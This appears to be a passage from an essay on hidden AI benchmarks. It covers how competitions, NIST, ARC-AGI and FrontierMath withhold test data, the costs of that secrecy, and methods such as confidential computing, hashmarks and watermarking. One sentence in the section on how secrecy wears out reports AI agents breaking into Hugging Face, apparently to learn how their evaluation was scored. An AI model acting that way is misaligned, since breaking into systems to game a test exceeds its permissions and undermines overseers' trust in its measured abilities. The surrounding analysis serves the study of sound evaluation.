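| The labels | Participants can get scores only from the organisers | Nobody can compare errors with the right answers, but anyone can study the inputs or label them by hand |
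| The inputs too, by running participants' programs on the organisers' machine | No further effect, because scores still come back | Nobody can study the cases, though people may know what kind of cases they are |
| Most of the feedback, by allowing few submissions or rounding the scores | Limits it | Little effect |
| All feedback, until one final scoring on a set never used before | Blocks it for that set | Little effect if people have the inputs |
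| The kind of test | Also stops participants from tuning on similar cases of their own | Blocks designs made for that kind of case, unless people guess it |

Organisers usually combine several of these measures. Hiding the labels alone does little to prevent human adaptivity. Even without the labels, the wildlife researcher would have noticed that her test photographs were infrared.

Limiting feedback reduces how many bits of information a team can get about the test set. Suppose a team sees 100 scores, each rounded to a tenth of a percentage point, and then designs its final method. Each score is one of 1,001 values, so the team receives up to about 1,000 bits, and the worst-case margin of error on 10,000 test cases is 18.6 points. With three scores rounded to whole points, it receives up to about 20 bits and the margin is 3.0 points. Neither margin holds if the team also has the test inputs.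 Thresholdout and the Ladder are more refined ways of limiting feedback.

### Hidden labels in PASCAL VOC

The PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge (VOC) ran every year from 2005 to 2012. In its later years, programs had to find 20 kinds of object, such as cars, cats and sofas, in photographs from Flickr. The organisers published the test labels until 2007. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues explain in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* that the organisers stopped in 2008 partly because of signs that people were choosing settings on the 2007 test data and reporting only the best result.

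From then on, participants received labelled images for training and validation, and later the test images without labels. They had about three months to run their methods and upload the predictions to an evaluation server. The organisers accepted one entry per method, and a team with several similar versions had to pick one before it knew the scores. According to *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Homepage*, they also required an institutional email address to prevent anyone from registering several times to get extra attempts.

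Everingham and colleagues thought hiding the test images too would be the safest option, but decided against it because running all the participants' software themselves could have been extremely expensive. They acknowledged that participants could compare different settings by looking at their results on the test images, or even label the images by hand, and relied on honesty and the three-month limit to prevent this.

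For the simplest task, the time limit did little to prevent someone from labeling the test images by hand. The 2012 challenge had about 11,500 images for training and validation and about as many for testing. At ten seconds per image, one person could note which of the 20 kinds of object appeared in every test image in about 32 hours. Outlining each object would take far longer, but looking through a few hundred images for ideas takes an afternoon. Everingham and colleagues report no known problems apart from the multiple submissions, but they had no way of detecting someone who only looked at the test images.

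Inputs can also reveal more than the organisers intend. In one VOC task, a program had to identify what a person in a photograph was doing, and a box marked the person in question. At the 2011 workshop, critics pointed out that the shape of the box could help distinguish walking and running from other actions. In 2012, the organisers added a version that marked the person with a single point instead.

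### Hidden inputs at NIST

NIST keeps the images for its face recognition tests to itself. Patrick Grother, who works on the tests, told Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that this "reduces the opportunities to cheat". Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, describe how NIST handles a submission, and NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* gives the packaging steps for a related test. From upload to published score, the process is roughly this:

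1. The developer trains the software on other images, since NIST supplies none for training, and signs a participation agreement.
2. The developer fits the software to a standard C++ interface, runs it on a set of validation images, encrypts the package and sends NIST a download link.
3. NIST runs the software on the same validation images and checks that the outputs are identical. These images need not resemble those in the test, so passing this check is no evidence of accuracy.
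4. NIST times the software and asks for a faster version if it is too slow.
5. NIST runs the software on the hidden images. The software may use only the computer's main memory unless NIST specifies otherwise. If it tries to contact a server, NIST stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports.
6. NIST calculates the error rates, updates its comparison with other developers' software and publishes the report.

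The developer can submit again four months after the previous submission. Grother and colleagues say the wait is meant to slow down tuning to the test data and save computing resources. This allows only three submissions a year, but each report gives separate error rates for different datasets, population groups and types of image. A developer can see which groups or types of image its software does badly on and work on those next, though without seeing the images.

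Developers also know roughly what the hidden images are like. Grother and colleagues tell them that the people range in age from a few months to at least 90 years, and that the eyes in mugshots will be 40 to 300 pixels apart. Developers can therefore design their software for these kinds of images, but can't fit it to particular faces. This suits the test's purpose, which is to measure how a product performs when a customer uses it as supplied.

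NIST has since split the programme into one for face recognition and one for other kinds of face analysis, without changing the submission procedures, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*. In July 2026 it launched a hidden testbed for AI models in general. Some organisations contribute unpublished datasets, each with a task, and others contribute models. The testbed started with three tests and the results of one model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests (NIST, 2026).

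### One final score

Kaggle reduces algorithmic adaptivity by withholding private scores until the competition ends. Each team chooses its final entries, usually two, before the deadline, and their private scores decide the ranking. In many competitions, teams can still study the private inputs. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter format, in which entrants submit their models and Kaggle runs them on a secure machine without network access.

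A research team can set up something similar for itself with a lock box that it opens only once. In *A preregistered, open pipeline for early cerebral palsy risk assessment*, Segado, Prosser and colleagues (2026) combined a lock box with preregistration, which means publicly recording a plan before carrying it out. They wanted to identify babies at high risk of cerebral palsy from one- to two-minute videos. One sign of risk is the absence of small "fidgety" movements at three to four months.

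They put 186 of their 925 usable videos in the lock box before choosing any software. They then preregistered each stage before starting the next:

- the program for tracking the babies' limbs, before calculating any measurements
- the 38 movement measurements, before training the classifier
- the trained classifier, before opening the lock box

To choose the tracking program, clinicians had to watch how well it followed babies in real videos. Segado and colleagues used videos from other sources and from their training set, so nobody could choose the program based on how well it worked on the lock box videos.

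The classifier ranked a random baby without fidgety movements as riskier than a random baby with them 77% of the time on the lock box and 73% of the time on average in cross-validation, so there was little sign of overfitting. But only 19 babies in the lock box lacked the movements, so the lock box figure is imprecise. A standard approximation gives it a 95% range of about 64% to 90%.

The study's results also depended heavily on the cut-off above which the classifier would call a baby high-risk, which Segado and colleagues had not preregistered. When they chose the best cut-off using the lock box results, the classifier found 10 of the 19 babies and raised 16 false alarms among the other 167. With the best cut-off from the validation set, it found 11 but raised 41 false alarms. They present the result from the lock box cut-off only as an illustration, and plan to preregister the cut-off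 next time.

### Answers that nobody has yet

Organisers can avoid having to hide the answers by setting questions before the answers exist. CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, has done this since 1994. Every two years, laboratories tell the organisers about proteins whose three-dimensional structures they expect to determine soon, or have determined but not published. The organisers release only the amino acid sequences. Teams predict the structures, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results.

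CASP separates automatic servers from expert groups. A server must return its prediction without human help, usually within three days. An expert group has about three weeks, and its members can read the literature, look at the servers' predictions and overrule their own software. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which far outscored every other entry in 2020, took part as an expert group. Because an expert group's score reflects its people as well as its software, comparing it with the servers' scores on the same proteins gives some idea of how much human judgement adds.

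Sculley and colleagues describe several Kaggle competitions that work in a similar way. CAFA 5 began in 2023. Its 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that laboratories had not yet determined, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings. In the Konwinski Prize, a programming contest, even the test inputs did not exist when teams submitted their models. The organisers froze the models for three months and then tested them on software problems that people had reported in the meantime.

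With this design, nobody can study the test cases or find the answers online. The new cases may also differ from those available during development, so the test measures something slightly different from an ordinary held-out test. The result is often closer to what users want to know, but a fall in the score could also mean that the new cases are harder.

### Blind analysis in physics

Physicists often can't keep the data from the analysts, because the same team runs the detector and interprets what it records. So they hide the answer instead. In one form of blind analysis, a computer adds a secret number b to the quantity x that the team is measuring, and the analysts see only

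x + b

Every run of the experiment gets the same b, so the analysts can still look for faults and check whether the runs agree. But they can't tell whether a correction brings the result closer to the value they expect. Once they settle every step of the analysis, someone reveals b, and they publish the result whatever it turns out to be.

The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, which measures how particles called muons wobble in a magnetic field, put the secret number into the equipment. Two people outside the team set the experiment's clock to run at a slightly wrong rate and kept the exact rate secret until the team had finished analysing its first data in 2021.

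When physicists search for a new particle, they may instead hide all the events in the energy range where it would appear and use the events on either side to set the rules for selecting data. The group that saw two peaks for the A2 meson would have found it much harder to favour data with two peaks if it had hidden that region.

Blind analysis lets analysts study their data closely and adjust for every oddity they find, which would be human adaptivity in a benchmark. In physics this usually does no harm, because the aim is to measure something with these particular data, not to show that a method will work on new data. The main danger is that the team will stop looking for mistakes once the answer looks right, and hiding the answer prevents that.

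### The case for competitions

Sculley and colleagues, who are all current or former Kaggle staff, believe competitions should be the standard way to evaluate generative AI. They consider leakage, including contamination, the most serious problem. Their rule of thumb is to treat a test as leaked once anyone has shared it online or sent it to a model over a network. By this rule, nobody can safely test a commercial model twice with the same questions, because the first test sends them to the company's servers.

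Sculley and colleagues would therefore replace fixed benchmarks with a steady supply of new tasks. If thousands of teams attempt a task at the same time, it is equally new to all of them and their scores are directly comparable. Other researchers can't repeat the test later under the same conditions, but Sculley and colleagues would rather give up some reproducibility than rely on a leaked test.

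One objection to deadlines is that they shut out good methods that arrive late. Sculley and colleagues reply that combining Kaggle submissions has brought little or no improvement over the top entries, so the competitions must already extract nearly all the useful information in the data. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because combining methods helps most when they make different mistakes. The lack of improvement could also mean that the entrants all used similar approaches, and a new approach might still do better.

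Their argument is strongest for contamination and algorithmic adaptivity, and weaker for human adaptivity because a competition announces its subject months in advance. For the AI Mathematical Olympiad, an international team of mathematicians wrote new problems, so entrants could not have seen them. But entrants knew the problems would be national-level competition problems and could build their systems accordingly. A high score is good evidence of how well a system solves similar problems, but much weaker evidence of how well it solves problems of an unexpected kind.

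Some winning methods work beyond the competition's data. In a contest to predict how quickly mRNA vaccines degrade, the organisers found that the solutions also worked on RNA sequences much longer than any in the competition. Finding this out required an extra test, because the competition score could not show it.

### ARC-AGI's three kinds of test set

The organisers of ARC-AGI follow Chollet in wanting problems that a system's developers did not anticipate, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains. ARC-AGI-2 uses the coloured-grid puzzles described earlier. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Each has three kinds of test set:

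| Set | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 120 puzzles, plus training puzzles | 25 games | Anyone |
| Semi-private | 120 puzzles | 55 games | ARC Prize, which sends them to companies' servers when it tests their models |
| Private | 120 puzzles | 55 games | A small number of trusted parties |

The semi-private sets exist because companies do not hand over their best models. NIST can run a developer's software on its own machines, but ARC Prize has to send its puzzles to the company. ARC Prize requires each company to agree not to keep the data, but acknowledges that some may leak over time. It leaves web search off during tests because the model could reveal the puzzles in its searches. It also tells companies not to expect repeated rounds of testing to help them improve a model.

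With open-source programs, ARC Prize can follow NIST's procedure more closely. The developer submits a Kaggle notebook that runs everything automatically. ARC Prize checks the code for anything that could record or send out the puzzles, replaces the public dataset with the semi-private one, and runs the notebook, which must finish within 12 hours.

The private set is for the prize competition. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams made 15,154 submissions in 2025, about ten each. Scores on the semi-private puzzles appeared on a leaderboard during the contest, and the private puzzles decided the final result. The winning program solved 24% of the private puzzles.

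ARC Prize also compares public and semi-private scores. It accepts an open-source program's result only if the two scores are within 10 percentage points for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. This check would catch a program that had stored the public answers, but it is a poor test for milder overfitting to ARC-AGI-3 because the two sets are not equally hard. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published in April, ARC Prize described the public games as much easier than the hidden ones, but in its current policy it describes them as harder than the semi-private games.

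For ARC-AGI-3, the organisers also withhold some information about the kind of test, by deliberately making the hidden games different from the public ones, with little overlap in how they work. They made this change because they believe leading models had already trained on huge numbers of puzzles resembling those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The games' names are four-character codes such as "vc33", because a descriptive name might give away the goal.

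They also tested how well human insight carries over from one game to another. They hired researchers to build harnesses, which are programs that guide a language model through a task, and gave them only three of the public games. Then they ran the harnesses on all the public games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, it scored 0% either way. The organisers conclude that gains on seen games do not carry over to unseen ones. But neither game was among the three the researchers were given, so this example shows that a harness can help a great deal with one unfamiliar game and not at all with another.

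The official leaderboard therefore excludes systems built specially for ARC-AGI-3. It covers general-purpose models, which all receive the same short prompt, with no tools from ARC Prize and no harness containing strategies for the games. It also leaves out scores on the public games, since a program that replays recorded human moves can get 100% on them. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a company could also train a model on many artificial games resembling these. ARC Prize can inspect a harness, but it can't see what a company used to train its model, so it has to rely on trust again.

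## What secrecy costs and what it fails to prevent

With a hidden test, organisers need to trust developers less, but everyone else has to trust the organisers. Outsiders can't check whether the answers are right or whether the questions measure what the organisers intend.

Many errors can go unnoticed in a benchmark whose problems are mostly secret. FrontierMath contains several hundred very hard mathematics problems, of which its creator, the research institute Epoch AI, has published only 12. In June 2026, 19 months after announcing the benchmark, Epoch AI released a second version because an audit had found errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Scores rose for all models, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that their ranking stayed similar. The errors had therefore made models look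 worse at mathematics than they were, without much distorting comparisons between them.

Public benchmarks also contain wrong answers, but anyone can find and report them. The organisers of a hidden test can check it themselves, but an audit happens only when they decide to do one. In January 2026, Epoch AI had noticed errors in two of the 50 hardest problems. Five months later, it completed a full audit, in which AI flagged suspicious problems for people to review, and corrected or removed 19 of the 50.

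Outsiders also can't read a model's wrong answers to find out what went wrong. Organisers want to prevent developers from doing this kind of error analysis, but other people have good reasons to want to know how a model got its score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, conceded in an online comment that privacy makes progress on the benchmark "less legible to the public".

Epoch AI partly solves this by asking the people who wrote the problems to read the models' solutions, and then publishing their comments. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives several examples. One author found that the solutions to two of his problems were valid but used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Another thought that models failed on his problem because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. Readers can learn something about how models work from these comments without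 seeing the problems, but they see only the comments that Epoch AI chooses to publish.

### Publishing the design but not the questions

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content (its questions, answers and scoring rules) private while publishing its design (what it should measure and the evidence that it does). Their precedent is the SAT, the American university admissions test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well SAT scores predict university grades.

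Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards rank language models on unpublished questions written by experts. The company describes its general method, but outsiders can't reproduce the results, analyse errors or confirm that a model has never seen the questions. Stanford's HELM publishes nearly everything, including the prompts, model outputs and scoring code for 42 scenarios, and withholds only some sensitive material, such as certain medical items. This lets anyone check a score, but it also lets developers train on the questions.

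Publishing a test's design would let outsiders judge whether the test suits the claims people base on it. But it would not have exposed FrontierMath's wrong answers. Finding such errors requires someone who can read the questions, such as an independent auditor who promises to keep them secret.

The proposal is also inconsistent about scoring rules. Truong and colleagues would hide them, partly because developers can optimize for a rule they know, but their conclusion recommends publishing "scoring methods". Publishing them seems better, since a score means little to readers who don't know what counts as a correct answer.

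A public design also tells developers what kind of test to prepare for, which weakens the unforeseen-conditions claim but not the same-distribution claim.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

The organisation that keeps a test secret may have interests of its own. Scale AI sells training data to AI developers and also ranks models. Truong and colleagues point out that the training data may resemble the test questions, which would give Scale AI's customers an advantage even if no question leaked.

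FrontierMath caused a public dispute of this kind. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark, up from less than 2% for earlier models (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI revealed only then that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. A LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. They had signed confidentiality agreements and were instructed not even to email each other about the problems.

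Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, along with having their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 problems whose solutions Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with the contributing mathematicians.

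Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several readers objected that OpenAI could still use scores on the problems to choose between versions of a model. The agreement did not rule out this form of algorithmic adaptivity.

Besiroglu also mentioned a set of problems "unseen" by OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's statement, however, OpenAI would receive the questions in the planned set of 50, and only the solutions would stay hidden. OpenAI's staff could therefore study the questions or try to solve them.

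The evidence that this access inflated OpenAI's scores is weak. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that o3 scored lower in Epoch AI's own test in April 2025 than OpenAI had announced. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests other explanations for such differences. OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing power, and it tested its models on 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

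A later, more informative comparison used the 48 private problems in the hardest tier. OpenAI had 28 of them, with solutions, and Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 that OpenAI had (18%) and 10 of the 20 it did not have (50%). Epoch AI concludes that there is no evidence of overfitting, which would have produced a higher score on the problems OpenAI had.

However, the result does not rule out overfitting. If the two sets were equally hard for the model, a difference this large in either direction would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The 20 problems were therefore probably easier, which could hide some overfitting to the other 28. Scores from companies that had neither set would show how much easier the 20 problems were.

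Developers can get high scores without OpenAI's access. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, led the corrected benchmark with 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest tier.

One way to avoid such disputes is to give the test to an organisation with no commercial stake in the results, such as NIST. Another is to disclose every payment and grant of access from the start. When xAI paid for a test of its Grok 4 model, Epoch AI disclosed the payment alongside the results and said it had kept full editorial control.

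### Questions that reach a company's servers

A company that runs a language model on its own servers receives every test question in full and can store them all, whereas someone who takes the SAT will remember only a few. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of published studies, which found that 42% of them may have leaked a total of about 4.7 million test samples from 263 benchmarks to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers who ran those studies had used services whose terms did not guarantee that OpenAI would keep their inputs out of training. OpenAI could therefore have trained on the samples, but this does not show that it did.

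If a developer has released a model's weights, evaluators can run the model without using the developer's servers. Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on the servers of another company, Fireworks, "for data security". Those servers produced so many errors that Epoch used a random sample of only 100 problems, which made the score less precise.

Rajore and colleagues suggest two ways to test models whose weights are secret. In confidential computing, the model's owner and the test's owner each send encrypted files to special hardware. The hardware decrypts them in a protected area that even its operator can't read, runs the test and releases only the results. In secure multi-party computation, the two owners' computers exchange scrambled messages that reveal nothing except the final result, so neither owner has to trust special hardware.

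They measured the cost on a language model with 7 billion parameters and a test of 5,153 samples:

| Method | Time per sample | Data sent for the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test on a trusted third party's machine | 0.053 seconds | 26 gigabytes |
| Confidential computing | 0.054 seconds | 26 gigabytes |
| Secure multi-party computation | 12.3 seconds | 199,000 gigabytes |

Confidential computing is the more practical option. The multi-party method also requires both sides to know the model's architecture, which many companies keep secret. But neither method works unless the company agrees to take part. Both still return scores, so neither prevents algorithmic adaptivity.

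*Hashmarks* (2023) describes how to publish the questions while hiding the answers. It uses a hash function, which converts text into a string of characters that is practically impossible to convert back. Experts publish each question with the hash of its answer. A developer then hashes the model's answer and checks whether the two strings match. The method is intended for subjects such as bioterrorism, where a public answer key would be dangerous.

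A hash changes completely if a single character of the answer changes, so the method suits only questions with one short, unambiguous answer. Anyone can also hash a guess and check whether it matches. *Hashmarks* recommends a slow hash function, which could take about a minute per guess on one processor core. At that speed, trying every option of a four-way multiple-choice question takes about four minutes, and trying a list of 10,000 chemical names takes about a week. A language model could shorten the search by ranking the most likely answers first.

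Hashing keeps the answers out of web crawls, but it does little to prevent algorithmic or human adaptivity, because developers can still read all the questions and check their models' answers as often as they like.

Organisers can also try to detect contamination afterwards. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) proposes having a language model rephrase the questions before publication so that the wording carries a hidden statistical pattern. A model that trains on these questions picks up traces of the pattern, which a test can detect. Watermarking doesn't prevent contamination, and it can't reveal that a developer read the questions and designed a model to suit them.

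### Patterns that public examples give away

Organisers usually publish some examples so that developers know what to expect. If the hidden questions follow the same patterns as the examples, a model can learn those patterns without seeing any hidden questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured how much a model can gain this way.

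One of the benchmarks they studied was VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes, such as how many objects of some kind are in a room. Its designers generated most of the questions from templates. Brown and colleagues' Test-set Stress-Test works like this:

1. Divide the questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a language model on the text of four parts, with the correct answers but without the videos.
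3. Score it on the fifth part, again without the videos.
4. Repeat until each part has been the fifth part once.

The model's average score rose from 24.7 to 42.7 after this training, a gain of 17.9 points when calculated from unrounded scores. It had never seen a video or trained on the questions used to score it. Some of the patterns are easy to spot. For example, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". Several questions can share a scene, so the model might have learned about particular rooms, but keeping all of a scene's questions in the same part of the data only reduced the gain to 17.0 points.

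VSI-Bench is public, but each round of the procedure imitates a benchmark with four fifths of its questions public and one fifth hidden. Comparing public and hidden scores would not reveal these patterns, just as it would not reveal the wildlife researcher's conversion to grey. The gain is misleading only if people take the score as a measure of how well a model understands video.

Another experiment used no test questions. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions they generated from VSI-Bench's templates, using different scenes. The model's benchmark score rose by 20.4 points, to 57.1, when it was given the videos, and by 18.8 points, to 44.7, when it was not. Access to the videos added 10.8 points before training and 12.4 after, so the model had mostly learned to answer without them. Hiding every test question would not have prevented this, because generating the training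 questions required only the templates.

Questions in other benchmarks reveal much less about their answers. On MMMU, which requires specialist knowledge and doesn't use templates, the stress test lowered the score by 0.7 points. GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, probably by drawing on subject knowledge from its training.

Designers can respond by removing the most predictable questions. Brown and colleagues used hand-written filters to remove 54% of VSI-Bench. The trained video model's score without videos fell to 32.0, and its score with them fell less, to 48.7, leaving a gap of 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left an average gap of 12.4 points, so the improvement came from choosing the right questions. However, they did not repeat the stress test on the remaining questions, and pruning can create new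 patterns. The stress test also finds only patterns in the text that its language model can learn.

If the test is hidden, only the organisers can check it for such patterns. For VSI-Bench, the stress test took about 36 minutes on a single graphics processor, so organisers could easily run it and publish the result as part of the benchmark's design.

### How secrecy wears out

Keeping a test secret may not protect it for long. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how their evaluation was scored, according to an investigation that the evaluator METR published the following month. A hidden test can also lose its value without a break-in or leak, because developers can learn from each round of results what the organisers tend to test.

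Truong, Wang and colleagues model this in *Strategic Evaluation* as a game between an evaluator and a developer. Society cares about a set of tasks, such as answering legal questions or translating a particular language, but the evaluator knows about only some of them. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list, a developer who cares only about the score has no reason to work on anything else. If the evaluator draws tasks at random from a private list, the developer has to prepare for everything that might come up, including tasks the evaluator doesn't know about. If the developer's guesses about the test match society's needs, its best strategy is also best for society.

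A score based on one random task is very noisy. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of σ, averaging k tasks reduces the noise to about σ/√k. But the developer then learns about k tasks in every round and begins to specialize in what the evaluator tests. After t rounds, under some simplifying assumptions, the loss to society is at most

4B · kt / (kt + N)

Here B is the largest possible difference between two models on any task. The loss can't exceed B anyway, so this limit is informative only while kt is less than a third of N. With 400 tasks, it stops being informative once the developer has seen about 133 of them. An evaluator that uses ten tasks a week reaches that point in 13 weeks. One that uses two a week takes more than a year to reach it, but its scores are over twice as noisy.

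Writing fresh questions every week prevents developers from memorizing the test, but if the evaluator always chooses tasks in the same way, they can all still learn which tasks to work on. The evaluator also has to find out what the test neglects, for instance from users' reports of failures, and add it.

Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks based on the results of 48 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. The tasks drew on eight skills, and the evaluator began with tasks that used only four of them. Without correction, the loss kept growing over 200 rounds. When the evaluator shifted 10% or 20% of its test towards neglected tasks each round, the loss grew at first and then shrank.

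Faster correction lets the evaluator use more tasks per round, because what the developer learns goes out of date sooner. For fairly fast correction, their formula for the best number is roughly

k ≈ σ · √(ρN)

where ρ is the share of the test that the evaluator corrects in each round. With σ = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, ρ = 0.1 and N = 400, this gives only two tasks. The score would then have a standard error of about 21 percentage points, which few users would accept. The formula simply adds the variance of the score to a limit on the loss, and people who need precise rankings would give the variance more weight. The trade-off is more convincing than the exact number. The model also assumes that developers have definite beliefs about what the evaluator might test, which nobody can easily measure.

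Organisers who rotate their tests can write new questions of the same kind if they only want to claim that a model performs well on data from the same distribution. To claim that it can handle unforeseen conditions, they need new kinds of task, which take much more work to create. According to Truong and colleagues, HELM's organisers added about 20 benchmarks in five years, while other researchers produced hundreds every year. Any rotation also makes old and new scores hard to compare unless the organisers retest the older models, some of which companies may have withdrawn.
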